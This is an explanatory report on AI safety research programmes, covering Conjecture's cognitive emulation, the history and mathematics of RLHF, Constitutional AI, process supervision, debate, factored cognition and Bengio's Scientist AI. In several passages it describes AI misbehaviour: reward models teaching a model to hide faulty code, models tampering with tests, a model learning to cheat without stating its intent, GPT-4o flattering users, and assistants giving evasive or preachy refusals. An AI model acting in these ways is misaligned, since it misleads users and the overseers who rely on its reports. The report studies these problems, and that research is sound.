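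Some abilities don't fit into routines, such as writing in a particular style or responding very quickly. The fourth phase was about putting these into the model itself. Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to be able to teach the model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else had changed, and undo the step if they didn't like the result. Their example of an unintended change was a model that picks up human psychology from programmers' comments when its developers only wanted to teach it to code.

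The most ambitious idea was an "empty language model", which would first learn patterns without learning facts. Developers would then add only the facts that a particular job requires. An expenses model could learn about receipts and tax rules but nothing about computer viruses. Conjecture would then have much better reason to expect that it could limit a model's abilities, because the developers would know what had gone into it. They still couldn't be sure what the model would work out on its own, and it may be impossible to separate patterns from facts completely, since a model that learns how people argue also learns something about people.

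Conjecture said that it could not afford to train an empty language model, and invited funders to pay for one. It studied how to give existing models extra training with predictable results, and reported "significant progress" without giving figures. Lack of money is a good explanation for not building a full-sized version, but a less convincing one for not building a small version. By 2024, training a model the size of the original GPT-2 was cheap, and Conjecture employed people who could do it. They could have trained one on text with the facts scrambled, taught it a few hundred invented facts, and tested it for knowledge it shouldn't have. A clear success would also have given funders a reason to pay for a larger one.

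The fifth phase was CoEm itself. Leahy and Alfour gave the example of mathematics, where experts find proofs using many tricks that they have never written down and teach one another in conversation. Conjecture hoped to turn such expertise into programs that others could reuse, and considered doing this systematically a major milestone.

### No published comparison with a plain model

Conjecture's product page for the platform, *Tactics*, claimed advantages over conventional language models and agents in reliability, oversight and trust, but gave no measurements of them. Leahy and Alfour gave no benchmark scores for Tactics or CTAC when they described the first four phases of their plan. Conjecture's 2023 introduction promised "guarantees about what the system will do" but reported no tests of any.

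Once Tactics existed, Conjecture could quite easily have tested whether customers had to give up accuracy or money for steps they could read. It could have run one model on 1,000 old expense claims with known answers, once using a single prompt and once using a program with separate steps, with the same budget for each.

The safety claim needs a different test. Before the trial, engineers would list 50 things that each system should be unable to do, such as approving a claim with no receipt. A second team would spend a week trying to get each system to do them. If 48 of the predictions held for the program and 30 for the prompt, Conjecture would have had evidence that its approach makes AI easier to bound. To keep the engineers from listing only trivial limits, the second team could choose the 50 abilities and ask the engineers which ones each system had.

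Even good results would have been about office work with existing language models, whereas Conjecture was making a much larger claim about systems able to do advanced research. Tactics let people read the steps of a program, which CoEm needs, but it did not limit what the model could do within a step, so it was not a prototype of CoEm in the sense used here. Conjecture intended the empty language model to address that problem but never had the money to train one.

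ARIA also funded a project at Conjecture, but its support provides no measurement of how well CoEm worked.

### The end of the project

In March 2026, 15 months after the roadmap, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's short profile, *Connor Leahy*, describes him as its US executive director, now working on policy solutions to the threat from superintelligence. The profile doesn't explain why Conjecture ended, and this report hasn't established his reasons.

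He had supported a pause since 2023, so the move to policy work was not a sudden change of mind. He might have come to believe that CoEm couldn't work, but the move would make just as much sense if he still believed in CoEm and had run out of money, or expected dangerous AI to arrive before a slow research programme could finish. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea was good.

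## How did RLHF go from a safety idea to standard practice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also began with people worried about dangerous AI. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015, and seven years later it was part of ChatGPT. In between, he and his colleagues published a series of experiments that showed what the method did and roughly what resources it required.

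In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He worried instead that people might be unable to judge what a very capable system was doing, and he hoped a working version of RLHF would get others interested in that harder problem. At first he considered using feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

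### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model whether her plan to open a café is sound. The model writes two answers. Answer A points out that the rent is too high for the sales she expects, and answer B praises the plan. A person hired to compare answers, called a labeller, prefers A.

Developers collect thousands of such comparisons and use them to train a reward model. This network reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

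P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. If y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one, the penalty for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

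If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, it predicts that the labeller will prefer A with probability σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The labeller preferred A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If she had preferred B, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

The language model then answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase the average of

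r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy saved before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for differing from that copy, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what the labellers compared. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful text and left out the penalty. The model produced gibberish full of words like "easily" and "love", and the reward model scored this gibberish highly.

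The formula also shows how strongly training can amplify a preference. If training finds the best possible solution, it multiplies the odds of A relative to B by e^(0.8/β). That factor is 2.2 when β = 1 and about 3,000 when β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. A mild preference among labellers can therefore become something the model does almost every time.

### Robots and video games

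Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran the 2017 experiments, which didn't involve language. Christiano and colleagues started from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a formula for measuring success. Nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table, and an agent that maximises a rough formula may do something nobody wanted. The researchers connected this problem to then-recent concerns, including Bostrom's, about AI whose objectives differ from ours.

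Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a scoring formula, which provided a baseline. One agent trained on that score, while another learned only from people's comparisons of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robot tasks, the second agent nearly matched the first after 700 comparisons.

Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than the baseline agent, which was trained on the game's score. Labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score gave the baseline agent little to learn from until it passed one.

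The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made formula for scoring it, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated costs of $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. These figures were evidence against the objection that human feedback was too expensive.

The method could also fail visibly. When the researchers collected all the feedback for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what winning meant. Collecting new comparisons during training helped, because people could then judge the agent's new behavior.

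### Summaries

Christiano tried RLHF on a language model the same year, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up because the models of the time were too weak. Ziegler and colleagues tried again in 2019 with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

They first trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, using only 5,000 choices by labellers, who picked the best of four continuations each time. People preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness.

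Summarisation went less well, despite a higher preference rate. After the model had trained on 60,000 human choices, people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and they could check a copied sentence very quickly. A simple program that copied the first three sentences of each post did slightly better than the model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not measuring the kind of quality the researchers wanted.

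One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text. Its sentences were still fluent because training also penalized it for drifting too far from the original language model.

Ziegler and colleagues thought the work was important for both capability and safety. They saw it as a step towards methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, because people would have to communicate with the systems in ordinary language.

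The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), was much more convincing. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The baseline models had learned by imitating human summaries.

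A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times larger. Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the score of a larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion weights, by about 5 points to about 65%.

Training the bigger model took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days) and thousands of hours of labellers' time. The researchers acknowledged that they had not put the same amount of labour into writing better example summaries for the baseline. So the experiment shows that feedback worked very well, but not that it was the best use of the money.

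Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately overtrained some models against an early reward model. People's ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) gave long-term AI safety as one motive for the work. It said that false statements in a summary are easy to notice and do little harm, but that more capable systems would probably make mistakes that were harder to spot and more serious.

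### InstructGPT

By 2022, RLHF worked well on one narrow task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed into GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project.

About 40 contractors took part. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because putting nine answers in order gives 36 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on these rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

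Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and this is the result people remember. The smaller model was also far cheaper to run.

| Comparison with the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3, same size | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only on example answers | 73% |

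These baselines were stronger than they had to be. Two of the researchers found the carefully chosen prompt by holding a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the best one. The last row is the most informative because it separates the effects of human comparisons and imitation, both of which helped. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had.

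Most of the test prompts came from customers already using an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have given the new version an unfair advantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

### What InstructGPT cost

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion operations per second. Training the largest model on example answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two steps used about 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. This comparison leaves out the contractors' wages and earlier experiments.

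At least for the kinds of tasks its customers had, OpenAI could thus get a larger improvement from a small amount of extra training than from a model 100 times the size, as Ouyang and colleagues said. This was a good argument for alignment research that even an executive with no interest in AI safety could accept.

There was also an alignment tax. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training. In symbols, they added

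γ E[log π(x)]

to the objective, where x is now a piece of pretraining text, E is the average over such pieces, and γ sets how much this term counts. This rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. It removed most of the losses, and the model even overtook GPT-3 on one test, but it still lagged on translation and two reading tests.

The researchers cared about this tax for the same reason Drexler and davidad did. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote. They could also report how high the tax was, which no one could do for the architecture proposals.

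The safety results were more mixed than the preference results. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it had no such advantage without that instruction. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was more toxic when prompted to produce toxic text.

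This makes sense, since the model had become better at following instructions and some instructions are harmful. The researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and they described following harmful instructions as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

The labellers' habits also showed up in the answers. When asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that labellers, who were instructed to reward humility, had rewarded too much hedging.

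### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, worked on the obedience problem directly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, people asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one so that the researchers could train the model against it.

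The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model that had learned mainly one did much worse than chance at judging the other, because a refusal is harmless but not helpful. Training on both sets of data together worked fairly well, and better in larger models. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both.

Bai and colleagues also found that the alignment tax depended on model size. After RLHF, small models did clearly worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. The researchers argued there was little reason to release a model without RLHF.

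If Anthropic had tried RLHF only on small models, it would have concluded that the method greatly reduces a model's capabilities. A small prototype of one of these safety architectures could similarly make the architecture look worse or better than it would be at scale.

### Others take up the method

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after Anthropic's results. By the summer of 2023, RLHF was part of the training of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

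RLHF spread partly because other researchers could build on existing code and data. Ziegler and colleagues had released code, Stiennon and colleagues more than 64,000 comparisons, and Anthropic its helpfulness data. Researchers could also replace parts of the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it matched or outperformed existing methods and was much simpler to run. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback to make a model less harmful, starting from models that Anthropic had already made helpful with RLHF.

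A company could add RLHF to a model it already owned, see whether customers liked the result, and go back to the old model if they didn't. One reader found no component of this kind in cognitive emulation.

### The same tasks, a stated cost and a safety measurement

This table applies the three tests of a comparable demonstration to the five studies.

| Study | Baseline on the same tasks | Costs reported | Safety-related measurements |
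| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Agents trained on the true score | Comparisons, and computing and wages for Atari | Whether the agent did what the true score rewarded |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, imitation and simple copying | Number of choices | Accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Larger imitation models | GPU-days, rough labelling hours | Accuracy, and the effect of training too hard |
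| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, with and without extra help | Computing, and losses on public tests | Invented facts, toxicity and bias |
| Bai and colleagues | The same models before RLHF | Gains and losses by model size | Harmful replies to people trying to provoke them |

InstructGPT passes the first two tests easily. The smaller model beat the baseline with a tiny fraction of its compute, so the improvement can't be explained by using more compute.

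Whether it passes the third test depends on the claim. Ouyang and colleagues claimed that RLHF could make a model follow the intentions of a particular group of people, and they measured that well. They also specified whose intentions these were. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Christiano originally wanted methods that would work on systems more capable than the people training them. Ouyang and colleagues said directly that their work didn't address the problems that arise only with such systems. They called RLHF a building block for proposals that might address them, so their work demonstrated only one part of what Christiano wanted.

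### When labellers can't judge the answer

In all five studies, people could usually tell which output was better. A Reddit post takes a minute to read, and a backflip is easy to recognise. An invented example shows what can happen when people can't tell which output is better.

A user asks a model to repair a program, and the model is unable to. It can admit this, or it can hand over code that looks finished but contains a hidden fault. Labellers notice the fault 30% of the time and choose the honest answer. The rest of the time they choose the code. The reward model learns this pattern perfectly and scores the faulty code higher by

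log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

With β = 0.1, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of the faulty code relative to the honest answer by (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The reward model correctly predicts what labellers prefer and the training works as designed, but the resulting model hides its failures.

Hiring more labellers of the same kind makes this worse. If five of them vote independently, the majority chooses the faulty code about 84% of the time. The labellers need help finding the fault, such as tools that run the code or another AI that points out problems. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI to help people with evaluation for this reason. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal were supposed to do a similar job, so RLHF's success didn't make his question less important.

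### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

By early 2023, some people in AI safety thought RLHF had done more harm than good. The strongest complaint was that it had turned language models into products, which brought money and competition into a field they wanted to slow down.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried basic solutions, and that methods such as debate use the same ingredients as RLHF. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

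This baffled one commenter because it came so soon after ChatGPT, which UBS estimated had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The commenter believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and put its effect at around $10bn of extra investment in AI.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, its developers had trained it for conversation, and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. The two sides later turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. The critic had been thinking of total AI investment of $200bn to $500bn a year, so $10bn was an increase of 2% to 5%. The person replying accepted that figure and guessed that the extra money would bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two.

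They also looked for a natural experiment comparing RLHF with imitation. OpenAI had released one GPT-3.5 model trained to imitate highly rated answers and, shortly before ChatGPT, another trained with RLHF. Some users found the later model much better at conversation, but OpenAI might also have changed the training data. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically towards users in February 2023. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behaviour would suggest that imitation wasn't good enough for a commercial product.

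The InstructGPT results are better evidence than either case. Labellers preferred the RLHF model to the imitation model 73% of the time, a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But this measures preference, not sales, and ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in too many ways for anyone to say how much of its success came from RLHF.

Christiano's other defence was that the work would have happened anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would probably have done something equally good without the earlier safety work. The critic answered that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully enough that it would speed up commercial AI.

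Another commenter objected to this defence, arguing that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who built it first did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. This is fair, but it applies to the harm as well. The balance depends on whether safety researchers used the extra time better than companies did, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

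### Checkable answers and flattery

RLHF is still in use, but it is no longer the obvious choice for making a model more capable. For many tasks, developers can now use reinforcement learning without human feedback. A program checks the model's answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or runs tests on the model's code, and the model gets a reward if the result is correct.

OpenAI's o1 made this approach well known in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model with rewards for correct answers in subjects such as maths and programming. DeepSeek still used reward models of human preference for general requests, where no program could check whether an answer was helpful or harmless. Leading companies publish few details of how they combine the two methods, so it is hard to say how much of their training in 2026 depends on human preferences.

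Scoring answers by checking them avoids the labeller's blind spots, because an eloquent wrong answer scores no better than a clumsy one. But it can still reward a model for exploiting the score, for example by tampering with a test or writing code that works only for the cases the test includes. It also offers little help with the café owner's question, because nobody will know for a year or two whether her plan was sound.

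In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The café owner might well give a thumbs-up to answer B, which praises her plan. Early labellers rewarded copying and hedging in much the same way, but they worked from written instructions and researchers reviewed their work. Millions of users now rate answers about themselves without instructions or review.

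Before the release, OpenAI's trials with users had gone well. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The checks it used to decide whether a model was ready did not include a specific test for flattery.

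## Do other safety ideas follow the same pattern?

RLHF is only one case, and it might have spread for reasons that had little to do with its early experiments. Looking at five other safety ideas tests the hypothesis more widely. An idea counts as adopted here if a developer uses it to train or run a product, not if it has only received funding.

### Constitutional AI and its written principles

After an objectionable question, Anthropic's first assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, because labellers had rewarded evasion. Changing this with RLHF would have required new human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* describes a cheaper method, in which a model judges harm using 16 written principles.

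Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful explains how. The researchers tell the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. The new answer might warn that doing this would invade the neighbour's privacy. After up to four rewrites per prompt, they train a fresh model on the results. That model then writes pairs of answers, another model picks the less harmful answer in each pair, and these choices help train a reward model, which is then used as in ordinary RLHF. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, while a model supplied about 183,000 comparisons of harm.

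The baselines were models of the same sizes, up to 52 billion weights, that Anthropic had trained on human feedback alone. Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose between their replies. The models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than equally helpful baselines.

The comparison was a little unfair to the older method. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when the two were equally harmless, but the labellers who produced the older training data had no such instruction. The researchers suspected that this lowered the scores of the model trained on human judgements of harm. Still, the result would have been useful to a company that wanted fewer evasions.

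Even the largest model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms of its own answers, and asking it for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well. Drexler wanted independent critics, so this is only weak evidence against his design, but it does show that an answer can improve even when the criticism is poor. Too much training also made the models preachy. Some told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to almost any hostile prompt.

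Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models since 2023, and in January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its principles. In December 2024, OpenAI described a related method in which a model judges answers against written safety rules.

This fits the hypothesis well, but Anthropic ran the experiment and then adopted the method itself, so it didn't have to persuade another company. The method also fitted into training that Anthropic already did, whereas Drexler and davidad had to persuade people elsewhere to build something new.

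### Rewarding each step of a solution

A solution to a maths problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards such a solution because the feedback depends only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI using models based on GPT-4.

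People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers mostly gave the labellers wrong solutions that the latest reward model had rated highly, because these showed more about which mistakes it missed. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score.

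For example, suppose a model writes two solutions with six steps each. Every step in the first gets 0.97, so the solution scores 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. In the second, five steps get 0.99 but a doubtful division gets 0.40, for a score of 0.99⁵ × 0.40, or about 0.38, so the system submits the first.

Lightman and colleagues used one fixed model to write many solutions to each problem, and each reward model then picked one. The reward model trained with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, picked a correct answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, where process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

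These reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so for a fairer comparison the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large reward model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision again performed better. An earlier study of easier school maths had found little difference in final accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

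"Let's Verify Step by Step" said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The researchers hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. But they scored solutions by their final answers and did not measure whether the selected solutions had more honest or readable reasoning. Their argument that the method is safer because it rewards reasoning people have approved is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

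DeepSeek tried process supervision and decided against it, listing step-by-step reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 paper on R1. The company found that a single step in general reasoning was hard to define, and that judging whether a step was correct was hard without a lot of human labour. It also expected a model in training to exploit the reward model, which would then need retraining. DeepSeek found these reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computing during large-scale training.

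The two findings are compatible. Lightman and colleagues showed that process supervision was good for choosing among a model's solutions. They deliberately left that model unchanged, and called training it with reinforcement learning a natural next step. DeepSeek needed a way to train a model to write solutions.

Other researchers found ways to label steps automatically, and *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four of them. The basic idea is to have a model finish a solution many times from each step. If it succeeds eight times in ten from step three but only once in ten from step four, step four is probably a mistake. This takes much less human labour, but it gives up much of the original safety argument, because the labels now come from final answers and nobody has approved the reasoning.

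In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a more direct problem with rewarding what a model writes while it reasons. The group included Bowen Baker, who had worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*. When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it sometimes learned to cheat without stating its intention. Marking steps in a maths solution is different, but the result is a good reason not to assume that rewarding acceptable reasoning makes it honest.

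Step checking has survived better as a method used while a system is running. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues to support a checker that examines intermediate arithmetic and the sources of citations without knowing the correct answer.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A labeller who can't find a fault may still recognise it when someone points it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built on this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other and rewarding whichever convinced a human judge. The three researchers hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

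Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried the idea with language models and questions about science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Two copies of a model that had read the story each defended a different answer for three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Unlike the agents in Choi and colleagues' study, the debaters had to defend the answer they were given.

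The main alternative was "consultancy", in which one model argued for a single answer and the judge asked it questions.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues kept the total length of the arguments the same in debate and consultancy, so judges in debates didn't have more to read. But each consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. A company's model would presumably be right more often than that if it could choose which answer to defend, so consultancy is a rather weak baseline.

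The researchers made debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and using another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made judges less accurate. If this holds for harder questions, adding an opponent could make persuasive AI less dangerous.

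Debate also used a lot of computing. In the main experiment, each argument was the best of 16 attempts, so two debaters wrote 96 drafts per question over three rounds. Letting the judge read the story would have been far easier, and a language-model judge that did so scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues hid the story to imitate a future in which AI knows things its supervisors don't. However, a line quoted from a proof may give little help to someone who doesn't understand the proof, whereas people can easily check a quote from a story they haven't read.

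Later work supported both the promise and this doubt. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind found that debate beat consultancy on a wider range of tasks. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was clearest when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. Another group trained models to win debates, which Khan and colleagues had not done, and judges' accuracy improved modestly. In 2025 Irving and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute outlined how debate might support a case that an AI system is safe. Some of the same researchers also proposed new debate rules to deal with a dishonest debater who hides a flaw inside a very complicated argument. Both papers were theoretical, and the case for safety depended on unfinished research.

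No leading developer has said publicly that it trains production models by debate, though companies reveal little about their training. OpenAI came close to using half of the idea in 2024, when it trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code for human labellers, with no opponent to answer its criticisms. The company said it was starting to bring such critics into its RLHF work.

Better evidence might not have made much difference. Labellers can still judge the answers to most customers' requests, and programs can check the answers to many maths and programming tasks. Debate is meant for questions where neither method works. A company convinced by the experiments may still put off paying for debate until it has a product that needs it.

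### Dividing a question into parts that people can check

Ought, a non-profit research group, worked on factored cognition, in which people or models answer a large question by dividing it into smaller ones. Of the five ideas, this is the closest to cognitive emulation. Ought could also test it on its own product, Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described how to improve such a program by finding the step that fails and changing only that step. One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph it ranked most relevant and asked a GPT-3 model to answer from it. In all 14 of its mistakes, it had picked a paragraph that didn't clearly mention the placebo. The new program answered the question from each paragraph separately and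 combined the answers.

| Task | Test cases | Elicit's existing method | Final program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Say how well participants followed the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The program for placebos also included a route modelled on how the researchers read a paper. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one and checked whether any had received a placebo. This route added almost nothing, because whenever it found a possible placebo group, it gave no clear answer, on the grounds that participants might have guessed which group they were in. The researchers discovered this by reading the program's record of its steps, which is what such a program should make possible. But the human-like reasoning was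 the part that didn't work, which is an awkward result for cognitive emulation.

A simple search for words such as "placebo" was right 94% of the time on the first task, nearly matching the program. It scored only 10% on the second task, which was to describe the placebo.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Elicit's existing method already had two steps, so most of the experiments compared a simple way of dividing the task with a better one. The closest comparison to asking a model directly put the paper into the prompt, and it scored 69% and 30% on the two placebo tasks. The final program did far better. But the model could read only a few thousand tokens at once, and Reppert and colleagues thought their programs helped mainly by making better use of long papers. Later models can read an entire paper, so much of that advantage has probably gone.

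Asking about every paragraph costs more than asking about one, but Reppert and colleagues did not give a cost per answer, and they left reducing the cost to future work. They expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision" in performance.

This work appeared a month before Conjecture announced CoEm. It shows that a small organisation without a finished theory of safe AI could run a useful test of readable steps, using a commercial language model, 48 medical trials and a few rival methods, and publish the results.

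Elicit became a separate company later in 2023. Its product still divides a literature review into finding papers, screening them and extracting information, and it lets users see the passages behind an answer. This preserves a good deal of Ought's idea, because researchers can check intermediate results before relying on them. It also supports Conjecture's belief that some customers value readable steps, since scientists have to defend their sources whether or not they think about AI safety. Ought's larger ambition was for programs of this kind to replace end-to-end training, but the leading developers did not make that change.

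### Scientist AI, before the demonstration

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that AI learns goals of its own partly because developers train it to imitate and please people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. People could use it for research, including on safer AI, or to check the actions of other AI systems. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

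Scientist AI would treat its data differently from an ordinary language model. Suppose a shop's website says that its tea cures colds. An ordinary language model learns to predict sentences like that one. Scientist AI would record only that the shop made the claim. It would treat whether the tea cures colds as a separate unknown, and estimate the probability from all the evidence, including medical trials and perhaps the shop's interest in selling tea.

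LawZero wants to use the resulting predictor as a guardrail. Say an AI agent asks to delete a company's old backups. The predictor estimates a 2% chance of serious harm if the agent goes ahead and 0.1% if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds:

log(0.02 / 0.98) − log(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 3.0.

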